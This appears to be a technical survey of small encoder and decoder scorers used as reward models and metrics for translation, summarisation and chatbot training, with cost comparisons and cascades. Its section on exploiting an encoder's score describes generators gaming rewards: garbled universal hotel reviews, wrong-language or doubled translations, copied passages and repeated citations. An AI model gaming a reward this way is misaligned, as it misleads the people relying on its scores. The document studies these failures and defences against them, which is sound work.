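| Before training | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| CometKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| Both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

Training on CometKiwi alone raised both encoder metrics, CometKiwi and xCOMET, by 9 points and lowered BLEU by 8. The rise in xCOMET is only weak evidence of better translations, because related metrics tended to share errors in the selection experiments. BLEU may have fallen only because the translations became less literal. Training on the combined reward gave a more reassuring result. BLEU was at least as high as with training on BLEU alone, and CometKiwi rose about 70% as much as with training on CometKiwi alone.

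Part of the improvement came from learning the task itself, since the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference translations raised CometKiwi to 67.3. Training the generator to write out its reasoning before translating made little difference to the scores.

The gain can be very small when the generator already translates well. *R1-T1* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with COMET as the reward, using REINFORCE++, an algorithm that also compares each reward with a baseline. The model's average COMET score was 0.626 on the languages in the training data, compared with 0.623 for ordinary fine-tuning. On other languages, the averages were 0.521 and 0.508. A rise of 0.003 in the metric used as the reward is not evidence of better translations.

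The evidence is stronger when the evaluator is unrelated to the encoder. Wang, Meng and Zhou (2025), in *ExTrans*, trained a 7-billion-parameter generator to translate English literature into Chinese. One reward was CometKiwi's score. For another, DeepSeek-V3, a large generative model, compared each translation with one by DeepSeek-R1 and gave it 1 to 5 points. All versions of the generator also received points for detailed reasoning. GPT-4o then rated the literary quality of the translations.

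| Rewards for translation quality | GPT-4o rating (out of 100) | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| CometKiwi | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3's comparison | 82.4 | 60.3 |
| Both | 82.3 | 74.2 |

With CometKiwi as the only reward for translation quality, GPT-4o's rating rose by 10 points, though the reward for reasoning may account for some of that. The generative judge produced a larger gain, and adding CometKiwi to it made no difference to GPT-4o's rating. The fall in CometKiwi score from 74.2 to 60.3 shows only that training on a metric raises that metric, though Wang and colleagues treat it as proof that the reward is useful. The score of 60.3 could mean that CometKiwi misjudges literary language, or that the translations have faults that both generative judges overlook.

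### A small translation model in 13 languages

An encoder reward is most attractive for languages with few human translations, because a reference-free scorer needs only source texts. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) tested such a reward on NLLB-200, an encoder-decoder translation model for 200 languages. They trained the 600-million and 1.3-billion-parameter versions on about 1,000 English sentences, using one 24 GB GPU. The reward was the average of the CometKiwi score and the cosine similarity between the source and translation embeddings from LaBSE, a multilingual bi-encoder.

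Scores on chrF++, a metric unrelated to the reward, rose in all 13 target languages, from 0.1 points for Arabic to about 5 for Traditional Chinese. The smaller model gained 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.1 from three passes of ordinary fine-tuning on human translations of the same sentences. Training on the encoders' scores thus gave about four fifths of the benefit of human translations, although both encoders had themselves learned from translated text.

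Raters compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages without knowing which came from the trained model. For Traditional Chinese, which had the largest gain, they preferred the trained model's translation 68% of the time and the original model's 8% of the time. They had no significant preference for Turkish, Bengali or Polish, where chrF++ had risen by 0.4 to 2 points, but 50 pairs are too few to detect a small improvement.

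Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that gains are largest where the generator starts out weakest. That fits Traditional Chinese, which had the lowest starting score, partly because NLLB-200 confuses it with Simplified Chinese. But among the other 12 languages, those with higher starting scores tended to gain more (correlation 0.67). Scores also aren't strictly comparable across languages and scripts, so the study doesn't support a rule for predicting which languages will benefit.

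The KL penalty made little difference in this study. With β between 0 and 0.05, the best scores differed by 0.2 points for Basque and 0.6 for Traditional Chinese. The team used LoRA, which already limits how far a model can drift, but Tibetan translations still collapsed in a longer run.

### Entailment rewards for summaries

The clearest improvement in human ratings came from rewarding faithfulness. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter generator to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The scorer was an entailment model of the same size, which is an encoder-decoder but does the same job as the entailment encoders that check summaries.

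The generator receives a reward only at the end of each summary. This reward is the log of the probability of entailment, so it is about −0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and −4.6 for 0.01. For each token, the generator also receives log(*p*₀/*p*), another form of KL penalty, where *p*₀ is the original model's probability for that token and *p* is the current model's. The entailment reward has weight 1 − α and the KL penalty has weight α. The algorithm predates GRPO and estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average.

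People judged the summaries of 100 articles, with three people judging each summary. The first two rows of the table show the share of positive judgements, and the other rows show automatic measurements on the full test set.

| | Before | After, α = 0.2 | After, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported by the article (%) | 27 | 39 | 57 |
| Covers the important points (%) | 62 | 71 | 78 |
| Accepted by the entailment model (%) | 64 | 83 | 95 |
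| Words per summary | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Summary words that occur in the article (%) | 69 | 72 | 75 |

With the weaker penalty, the share of summaries that people accepted doubled, rising by 29 points. The share that the entailment model accepted rose by slightly more. Using the same model only to remove unfaithful examples from the training data before ordinary fine-tuning raised human acceptance to just 31%.

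The summaries became about a fifth shorter. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases under the stronger penalty in which the entailment verdict changed during training. In 27, the generator had dropped a detail, such as where or when something happened. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something vaguer, so that two astronauts who "landed in Florida" instead "returned to Earth". Both changes leave fewer details to get wrong. Raters still found the shorter summaries better at covering the important points, so the omissions did little harm here.

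Copying increased only slightly. The runs of copied words remained short, though more of the summary's words came from the article, partly because training removed invented details, whose words weren't in the article. The results depend on a capable generator, since a model with 220 million parameters cut its summaries to half the length of the references.

The entailment model still missed many errors, and training can't remove errors that the scorer doesn't detect. People rejected the best system's summaries in 43% of their judgements, although the model accepted 95% of that system's summaries on the full test set. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as calling Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador when the article never gave his job.

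### PairRM as a labeller of training data

In GRPO, the encoder scores new outputs at every step. It is simpler to score a large batch once, save pairs of better and worse replies, and train on those. PairRM, the DeBERTa model that reads two replies together, became a popular labeller for these pairs because it is small and free to download.

In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) used PairRM in a method called SPPO. They split about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, without the replies, into three parts, one for each round of training. In each round, the current generator wrote five replies per prompt. PairRM compared the replies with one another, and those with the highest and lowest average scores became the training pair.

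The usual way to learn from such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), but replaces the reward model's score with *r* = β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), where π and π₀ are the current and original generators' probabilities for the reply *y*. Training lowers the loss by making the better reply more likely relative to the worse one, so the loss can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls by a larger factor.

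SPPO avoids this by giving each reply its own target. If *P* is PairRM's estimate of how often a reply beats the generator's other replies, the loss is

[log(π(*y*)/πₜ(*y*)) − η(*P* − ½)]²,

where πₜ is the generator at the start of the round and η sets the strength of the update. A reply that wins more than half the time becomes more likely, and one that wins less than half the time becomes less likely.

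AlpacaEval 2.0 tested the generators by having an LLM judge compare their replies with GPT-4 Turbo's, then correcting for the judge's preference for long replies. After three rounds, a Mistral generator with 7 billion parameters won 28.5% of comparisons, and a Llama 3 generator with 8 billion won 38.8%. Wu and colleagues report that the method added more than 11 percentage points. They also found that generators trained on PairRM's choices with DPO tended to get worse on other benchmarks, while SPPO's gains carried over. An encoder with 0.4 billion parameters can therefore improve a generator about 20 times its size. PairRM had an advantage in these experiments, though, because its training data included UltraFeedback.

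*SimPO* (2024) introduced another loss for labelled pairs, which doesn't need the original generator's probabilities. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives a reply's score as *r* = (β/|*y*|) log π(*y*), where |*y*| is its length in tokens, and the loss as −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻ − γ). Dividing by the length stops long replies from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. The margin γ is the amount by which the better reply's score, *r*⁺, should exceed the worse reply's, *r*⁻.

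These losses work with labels from any source, so a better scorer can replace PairRM without other changes. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports higher win rates for SPPO with a newer preference model, GPM, than with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Larger decoders, which lead RewardBench 2, are now the more likely choice for labelling pairs when accuracy matters more than cost.

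## How do generators exploit an encoder's score, and what prevents it?

An encoder's scores are most accurate for texts like those in its training data. For other texts, the errors can be large in either direction, and training a generator on the scores makes overrated outputs more common. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Gehrmann connects it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

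Selection can exploit only the mistakes that appear among the candidates, whereas training can make rare mistakes more common. If the encoder overrates a mistake that the generator makes once in a million outputs, that mistake will almost never be among 100 candidates. But if it turns up during training and scores well, training makes it more likely, so it turns up more often in the next round and is reinforced again.

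A KL penalty doesn't rule this out. Suppose that training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original generator. In the best solution, the probability of an output *y* is proportional to

π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β),

where π₀(*y*) is the output's original probability and *r*(*y*) is its reward. Take a bad output that starts at one in a million and scores 0.7 higher than everything else. With β = 0.05, its weight relative to the other outputs grows by a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, so it becomes more common than all of them combined. (GRPO rescales the rewards, so the numbers differ there, but a rare output can take over in the same way.)

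Quality therefore tends to rise at first, while the encoder still ranks most outputs accurately, and then to fall as outputs it overrates become more common. The score rises throughout. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, trained translation generators on an encoder's reference-free score and tracked quality with BLEURT. In two of four runs, BLEURT rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. BLEURT fell from the start in another run and didn't fall in the other.

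### Universal translations

Some texts score well against any reference. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found such texts with minimum risk training, a method older than GRPO. For each source sentence *x*, the generator proposes 12 translations *ŷ*, and training reduces the expected loss

Σ *P*(*ŷ* | *x*) Δ(*ŷ*, *y*),

where *P* is the generator's probability for a translation and Δ is the metric's loss for it, given the reference *y*. This shifts probability towards high-scoring translations. Yan and colleagues applied the method to small models translating between English and German, Chinese or Finnish, using one metric at a time.

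The table shows the percentage change in each score for English to German. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative. Like COMET, UniTE is an encoder metric built on XLM-R, while BARTScore uses an encoder-decoder.

| Trained on | That metric | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 |
| COMET | +13.4 | −14.8 | −3.0 | +13.4 |
| UniTE | +19.1 | −31.7 | −11.5 | +2.7 |
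| BLEURT | +15.0 | −100 | −107 | −435 |
| BARTScore | +92.2 | −100 | −177 | −574 |

After training on BLEURT, the generator often output a garbled German hotel review praising the location and the staff. It produced one version of this review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical version for another 386. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you". Training on BARTScore led to German-to-English translations that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

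Training on BLEURT caused this problem only in translation out of English. In the three directions into English, it also raised COMET and UniTE scores. Training on BARTScore lowered scores on the other metrics in all six directions.

Yan and colleagues attribute the generator's hotel review partly to its training data, which contains many similar reviews and so makes such sentences easy to produce. They suggest that BLEURT overrates the review because its own training data has a related bias, but they didn't test this. BARTScore rates a text by its probability under a generative model, which they think makes it favour text that is easy to generate.

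Two remedies prevented the collapse. One was to mix the metric-based loss with the ordinary training loss, which rewards the exact words of the reference. With 40% or 60% of the weight on the metric, BLEU and BERTScore stayed level and the trained metrics rose. The other was to train on BLEURT combined with BERTScore or COMET. With either pair, the translations were as varied as the human references. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%, slightly more than training on COMET alone. All this evidence comes from automatic metrics, so any weakness the metrics share would go undetected.

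### A penalty for detectable errors

He, Wang and colleagues found that the most common overrated translations were in the wrong language or far too long or short. The correct English translation of one Chinese heading, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. A German translation scored 4.58, and the English heading followed by five invented rules scored 5.60. Such errors were rare in the early and middle stages of training and then surged, so checking the outputs early would not have revealed the problem.

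One training method, simpler than GRPO, has the generator write eight translations of each source. The encoder scores them, and the generator trains on the highest-scoring one as if it were a reference. To keep the generator from exploiting the encoder's score, the method gives a reward of −∞ to any translation that a language detector identifies as being in the wrong language, or whose length relative to the source falls outside a set range.

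The table shows average BLEURT scores on the test sets. The reward came from COMET-QE, an early reference-free version of COMET.

| Generator | Languages | Before training | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | English, German, Chinese | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion | English, German, Chinese | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | English, Ukrainian, Czech | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
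| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion | English, Ukrainian, Czech | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

In the last row, training without the penalty lowered BLEURT by 18 points but raised COMET-22 from 71.2 to 73.6. Many of the outputs were in the wrong language, which COMET-22 barely penalises, so evaluating only with COMET-22 would have shown an improvement.

Human preference studies also supported the version with the penalty. But the penalty can't catch invented content that is a normal length and in the right language, and language detectors are unreliable for languages with very little data.

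### WALAR: a reward for 101 languages

Liu and colleagues found similar problems with newer scorers. They trained generators on the reference-free score from MetricX-24, an encoder-decoder, and also scored examples of the resulting errors with xCOMET, an encoder. The task in the examples below was to translate an English sentence about USA Gymnastics into Chinese. MetricX scores range from −25 (worst) to 0 (best), and the best possible xCOMET score is 100.

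| Output | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Korean translation | 97.9 | −2.4 |
| Chinese translation, written twice | 90.0 | −2.9 |
| Chinese translation with an invented clause | 81.1 | −2.1 |

MetricX also gave −3.1 to an English paraphrase of the source, which wasn't a translation. Writing the translation twice works because both scorers accept an optional reference as extra text in the input, so the second copy can pass for a reference that matches the translation perfectly. A generator with 0.5 billion parameters ended up writing the translation twice in every output, but larger ones didn't.

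WALAR, the method that Liu and colleagues developed, combines three signals. The reward is −25 if the translation is in the wrong language, and otherwise

*R* = *q* + 20*F*,

where *q* is the MetricX score and *F* measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. To compute *F*, the encoder BGE-M3 produces a vector for every token, and software pairs source and translation tokens that are similar enough in both directions. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the length of the translation, recall is the number of pairs divided by the length of the source, and *F* is their F1. As in BERTScore, additions lower precision and omissions lower recall.

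Suppose a 20-token source has a 20-token translation with 18 pairs. Then *F* is 0.9 and adds 18 points to the reward. Adding ten invented tokens lowers precision to 0.6 and *F* to 0.72, which reduces the reward by 3.6 points.

Source words copied into the translation match perfectly, so *F* alone would reward leaving words untranslated. WALAR therefore removes passages in another language before it computes *F*.

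The table shows what each part of the reward contributed when Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX3, a multilingual generator with 8 billion parameters. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces, so it works across many languages.

| Reward | spBLEU | Wrong language (%) | Tokens per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.3 | 7.7 | 83 |
| MetricX | 2.4 | 92.4 | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 13.0 | 4.0 | 79 |
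| Full reward | 19.5 | 4.4 | 65 |

The human references averaged 62 tokens. The language check stopped the model from translating into the wrong language, but the translations were still too long, and spBLEU was lower than before training. xCOMET scored this version slightly above the one trained with the full reward, 71.9 to 71.3, even after Liu and colleagues gave wrong-language outputs the minimum score. An evaluation using only xCOMET would therefore have favoured the generator that added text.

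The weight of 20 came from tests on separate data. A weight of 5 raised spBLEU from 12.9 to 18.3, and a weight of 20 raised it to 19.7. At 25, spBLEU fell to 16.7 and the other metrics fell too, so the word-matching score can also be weighted too heavily.

Liu and colleagues tested the generators on 1,414 language directions. LLaMAX3's rating from Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM judge that also saw the reference, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. Two other generators, TranslateGemma and Qwen3, gained 1.0 and 0.5 points of spBLEU. For two of the directions, people compared LLaMAX3's translations from before and after training. They preferred the trained version in 42% of cases and the original in 24% for Azerbaijani to Portuguese, and in 51% and 10% for English to Kannada.

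Much of the benefit didn't require reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues used the same reward to pick the best of 32 translations and fine-tuned LLaMAX3 on the selected translations, spBLEU reached 18.8. NLLB-200, a much smaller model built only for translation, scored 24.3, higher than all three trained generators.

### Copying passages to pass a faithfulness check

In retrieval-augmented generation, a natural reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the retrieved passages support. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that generators raise this reward by copying. They judged support with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a language model rather than an encoder.

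A copied sentence is almost always supported. In RAGTruth, human annotators had marked 12.2% of the sentences that generators wrote themselves as unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. If a share ρ of the sentences is copied, the reward is

*R* = *s*ₐ + ρ(*s*_c − *s*ₐ),

where *s*ₐ and *s*_c are the shares of self-written and copied sentences that the judge accepts. Because *s*_c is larger, more copying raises the reward even if the generator's own sentences are no more reliable.

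The table shows the results when Pham and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Exact match is the share of reference short answers that appear in the generated answer.

| Training | Reward (%) | Copied words (%) | Words per answer | Refusals (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
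| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The KL penalty stopped the increase in copying, but refusals more than doubled. The copying penalty made the generator refuse most questions, and two thirds of its sentences contained so little information that the judge accepted them even without the passages.

An encoder would probably create the same incentive to copy. The encoder AlignScore also accepted copied sentences more often than sentences the generator wrote itself, though Pham and colleagues didn't use it for training. Training a generator with entailment rewards to summarise BBC articles increased copying only slightly, so the size of the problem depends on the task and the training method.

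Their own solution scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if less than half of it is copied, the passages support it, and the question alone doesn't. GRPO then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of answers, so an empty or copied sentence can't benefit from the good sentences around it. Across four generators and five datasets, the median error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38%, according to an LLM judge not used in training, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human annotators, who checked one generator on one dataset, found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported, down from 33.2%. However, a close paraphrase still counts as self-written, and the trained generators sometimes answer when the passages don't contain the answer.

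### Which remedies work

Among defences against errors that a program can recognise, hard checks have the best evidence. In tests with two scorers designed three years apart, a language check turned a collapse into a gain with one and removed most of the damage with the other. LLM judges need such checks too. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains agents to take notes on long texts, reports frequent reward hacking against its judge. Its training now gives no reward to answers that fail a screen for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length, even if they are correct. A different, larger judge evaluates the finished agent.

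A check can itself be exploited if it gives partial credit. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) added a reward for the share of cited statutes that are real. The generator raised this share by repeating correct citations. For example, an answer with six real citations and two invented ones scores 0.75, but citing each real statute twice raises the score to 12/14, or 0.86, even though both invented citations remain. Counting each statute once would remove the incentive to repeat citations.

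Combining scorers helps if they have different weaknesses. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues averaged the scores of two encoders, LaBSE and CometKiwi, which had a correlation of only 0.53 over 5,060 translations, so each added information. But neither encoder checks the language of the output, and LaBSE's cosine similarity is exactly 1 if the generator just copies the source. A language check covers this gap better than a third encoder of the same kind would.

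A KL penalty is weak protection on its own. WALAR's experiments all used one with β = 0.01, including the run with MetricX as the only reward, which ended with 92% of translations in the wrong language. A larger β might have helped, but it also limits real improvement.

Stopping training early can prevent a collapse in quality if a measure other than the reward is used to decide when to stop. In Garcia-Estrada and colleagues' longer run, the chrF++ of Tibetan translations fell from about 23 to below 2. This happened because all the translations in a group had come to score nearly the same, so GRPO magnified tiny differences between them into large updates, and not because the reward overrated a single error. Keeping the checkpoint that did best on separate data avoided the collapse, but this wouldn't have helped in the run where quality fell from the start.

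Retraining the scorer on the generator's new outputs addresses the cause most directly, because the training data then includes the kind of text the generator now writes. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) did this with a large generative judge while training a generator to write abstracts for grant proposals. The judge also trained on older outputs so that it would still recognise earlier tricks, and the reward came from a running average of the judge's weights so that it would not change abruptly. New tricks raised the reward briefly and then stopped working, even though the generator kept using them. The abstracts seemed to become more coherent, but this impression comes from reading a subset of them. An encoder would take much less compute to retrain this way, but it might not learn to recognise tricks as subtle as those a large judge can detect.

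## When does a small encoder serve better than a large generative judge?

A small encoder is usually the better choice for scoring many outputs on one well-defined task, if there are enough labelled examples to train it. A large generative judge is better when the criteria keep changing, or when checking an output takes several steps of reasoning. Much of the encoder's advantage comes from training on the task and not generating text, both of which are also possible with a decoder.

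### What a million scores cost

Reading a text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, ignoring the work for attention. Suppose each output, together with its question and reference answer, is 1,000 tokens long, and a GPU costs $3 an hour and can do 10¹⁵ operations per second. The software reaches 40% of that speed when reading but only 10% when writing, because a model writes one token at a time. The table shows the cost of scoring a million outputs.

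| Scorer | Operations | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 200 million parameters | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 17 minutes | $0.83 |
| Judge, 14 billion, verdict only | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 19 hours | $58 |
| Judge, 14 billion, writes 500 tokens of reasoning first | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 58 hours | $175 |

Without reasoning, the judge costs 70 times as much as the encoder because it has 70 times as many parameters. The real ratio may be smaller, since a small model often leaves more of the GPU idle. If the encoder ran at only 10% of the GPU's full speed, it would cost $3.33, about 6% of the judge's cost.

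Training the encoder also costs money. BERTJudge took about 20 GPU-hours, or $60 at this price, to train on a million labelled answers. If the 14-billion-parameter judge supplied the labels, they would cost another $58. The encoder would then start to save money overall after about two million outputs, or after about 200,000 if 100,000 training examples were enough. An encoder that someone else has already trained saves money from the start.

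A saving of $57 hardly matters for a single benchmark, but the largest judges cost far more. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) puts the fee for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about $12,000 per million judgments, even with little reasoning. Speed also matters when a generator has to wait for scores during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives typical response times of 10–70 milliseconds for specialised models and 0.5–5 seconds for models that write text.

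### Specialised metrics against prompted judges

Gehrmann tested CometKiwi on a benchmark built for reward models. For each pair of translations, chosen to be hard, a scorer had to pick the one that people had rated higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Scorer | German to English (%) | Chinese to English (%) | English to German (%) | English to Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
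| CometKiwi, 0.55 billion parameters | 59 | 59 | 68 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 77 | 61 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse, 32 billion | 62 | 76 | 69 | 79 |

CometKiwi beat GPT-4o on translations out of English but lost on translations into English. The scores are all whole numbers, so there may have been only 100 pairs per direction. If so, only the 18-point loss on Chinese to English is clearly larger than chance would produce. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and newer LLM judges were far better than CometKiwi at ranking whole systems in the 2025 WMT evaluation.

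Gehrmann's other experiment tested how well models judge whether a source article supports its summary, using SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgments of summaries in several languages. An mT5 encoder-decoder trained on SEAHORSE's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the human judgments, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for prompted judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is approximate because the judges' results cover only 7,793 of the 18,330 test examples, while mT5's figure may come from the full set. This mT5 has 13 billion parameters, so the result is evidence for training on the task but doesn't show that a small model would do as well.

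Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models are largely one subject that two groups of researchers study separately. Both score generated text, and their scores should match human judgment. In samples of up to 300 papers per field per year, fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. This count is rough because it relied on keywords such as "metric" and "reward". The translation benchmark fits this pattern, since its developers called for more sophisticated methods for hard pairs but had not tested any translation metrics.

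Gehrmann doesn't want research on metrics and research on reward models to merge completely. A metric usually measures one defined quality, whereas a chatbot's reward model has to cover many tasks and the developer's policies, such as which requests to refuse. Using the same scorer for training and evaluation would also risk metric interference, where optimizing a model for a metric makes that metric less reliable for evaluating the model.

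### Architecture or training?

These experiments compare models that differ in size, training data and architecture. Weller and colleagues' Ettin models, which pair encoders with decoders, come closer to isolating the effect of architecture. On the entailment dataset MNLI, their 400-million-parameter encoder reached 91.3%, while their 1-billion-parameter decoder reached 89.9%. Two-way attention and masked training thus more than made up for the encoder having less than half as many parameters.

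Accuracy rose more slowly as the encoder grew. It was 79.5% with 17 million parameters, 87.0% with 68 million, 89.2% with 150 million and 91.8% with 1 billion. For a task like entailment, there is little reason to use an encoder with much more than 400 million parameters.

Fine-tuning can matter much more than architecture. In the BERTJudge experiments, fine-tuning raised a small Qwen-3 decoder's multiple-choice accuracy by 37 points, and switching to an encoder trained on the same labels added another 5. A larger fine-tuned decoder can outperform an encoder, as Qwen3.5 did at marking unsupported text.

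### Decision models: scores without generated text

In September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, a hosted model that returns probabilities instead of text. A user sends a text with one or more questions, each asking for a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a score on a scale. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), named such models "System One models" after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic thinking. Many people prefer the name "decision model".

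Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output tokens are free. Scoring the million outputs in the estimate above would cost $42, about 50 times as much as running the small encoder. *The Thirty-Cent Judge* (paddo, 2026) describes using Jev to check 9,081 product matches in 13 minutes for 32 cents. It also points out that TypeSafe's launch tests measured agreement with other language models, not correctness.

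Jev is probably a decoder, although its output looks like that of an encoder with a classification layer. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, sent Jev about 10,000 requests and studied how response time changed with input length, among other clues. The evidence pointed to a decoder with an added layer that turns its vectors into probabilities. Hume calls this speculative, and TypeSafe hasn't published the design. If Hume is right, Jev is fast because it reads the input once and generates no text, and a model doesn't need two-way attention to do that.

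Several open counterparts are also decoders, such as Perplexity's Decider, a fine-tuned Qwen3.8. Laya, which *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) lists among the open models, is an encoder with 421 million parameters. Li, Miao and colleagues tested all three, along with GPT-6 and two reward models. The table shows their accuracy.

| Scorer | RewardBench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | Answers checked against evidence (%) | Final answers checked against a reference (%) |
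|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (LLM judge) | 92.5 | 93.1 | 88.4 | 96.7 |
| Jev | 92.5 | 78.6 | 87.3 | 94.0 |
| Decider (decoder, 27 billion) | 92.6 | 82.6 | 88.0 | 95.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (decoder, 8 billion) | 94.0 | 71.1 | – | – |
| PairRM (encoder, 0.4 billion) | 65.5 | 54.3 | – | – |
| Laya (encoder, 0.4 billion) | 47.3 | 48.9 | 68.9 | 64.0 |

Jev came within three points of GPT-6 on every benchmark except JudgeBench and cost 0.36% as much. GPT-6 was the most expensive judge in the study, but GPT-5.6 Sol was about a point more accurate on the public benchmarks combined.

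JudgeBench tests whether a judge can identify the correct one of two answers, which often requires working out the solution. Li and colleagues found that, across all the benchmarks, Jev trailed GPT-6 by 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. Style could also mislead Jev. When the wrong answer was written more elaborately, Jev was right 76.6% of the time and GPT-6 90.1%.

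The two small encoders did badly as general-purpose judges. Laya did no better than guessing on pairs of replies, perhaps partly because its input is limited to 512 tokens, including the instructions. Nearly all the pairs fit within PairRM's input limit, so length doesn't explain its low scores.

Raschka (2026), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, expects that on a narrow task Jev would be no better, faster or cheaper than a classifier built for that task, and that its real advantage is generality. BERTJudge's results fit this view, but Li and colleagues didn't include it in their tests.

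### A reference answer replaces some reasoning

A scorer that is given the correct answer doesn't need to work out the solution. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer per question, then used 14 decision models to check whether each reply agreed with it. Jev's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, close to the 93.1% of GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

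Scoring against a reference is especially cheap when many outputs share a question, as in best-of-*n* selection and GRPO. For 16 replies to one question, the reference and the Jev scores together cost $0.0051, compared with $0.0827 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. But a single wrong reference can spoil all 16 scores. BERTJudge also compares a reply with a reference, so a small encoder might do well in Jev's place, although Subramanian didn't test this.

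Subramanian's tests also suggest that these models struggle on JudgeBench more because they can't reason before answering than because they are small. A Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters scored 65.6% without reasoning and 84.0% with it. Kev-4B, a decision model of the same size, scored at most 68.3% without a reference. Reasoning took Qwen3.5 a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, while Kev-4B needed 0.7. An encoder that answers in one pass can't reason before answering either.

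### Sending uncertain cases to a larger judge

In a cascade, a cheap scorer judges every output first. If its most probable verdict has a probability of at least τ, the software accepts that verdict, and otherwise it asks a stronger judge. If the cheap scorer costs *c* per output, the stronger judge costs *C*, and a share *e* of the outputs goes to the stronger judge, the average cost is

*c* + *eC*.

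With a scorer as cheap as Jev, nearly all the cost comes from *eC*, so the saving depends on how many verdicts the software can safely accept.

Li and colleagues combined Jev with GPT-6 in a cascade and chose a threshold of τ = 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs. In an early test on 510 other pairs, the cascade kept 99.4% of GPT-6's accuracy for 57% of its fee. After they enlarged the test to 1,610 pairs, the cascade scored 93.4% for 41% of the fee, while GPT-6 alone scored 92.5%. Most of the added pairs were easy ones from RewardBench. On the JudgeBench pairs, the cascade sent 65% to GPT-6, cost 67% of the fee and scored 92.2%, slightly below GPT-6's 93.0%.

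They then ran the cascade on 570 new pairs from tests of correctness, with stricter thresholds chosen on 100 labelled pairs for each test. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, while Jev alone reached only 76.1%. But it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the fee.

An encoder can replace Jev only if its probabilities separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. PairRM's probabilities did this so poorly that the same method for choosing a threshold sent every pair to GPT-6. BERTJudge's calibration looks more promising, but its developers didn't test the model in a cascade with a larger judge.

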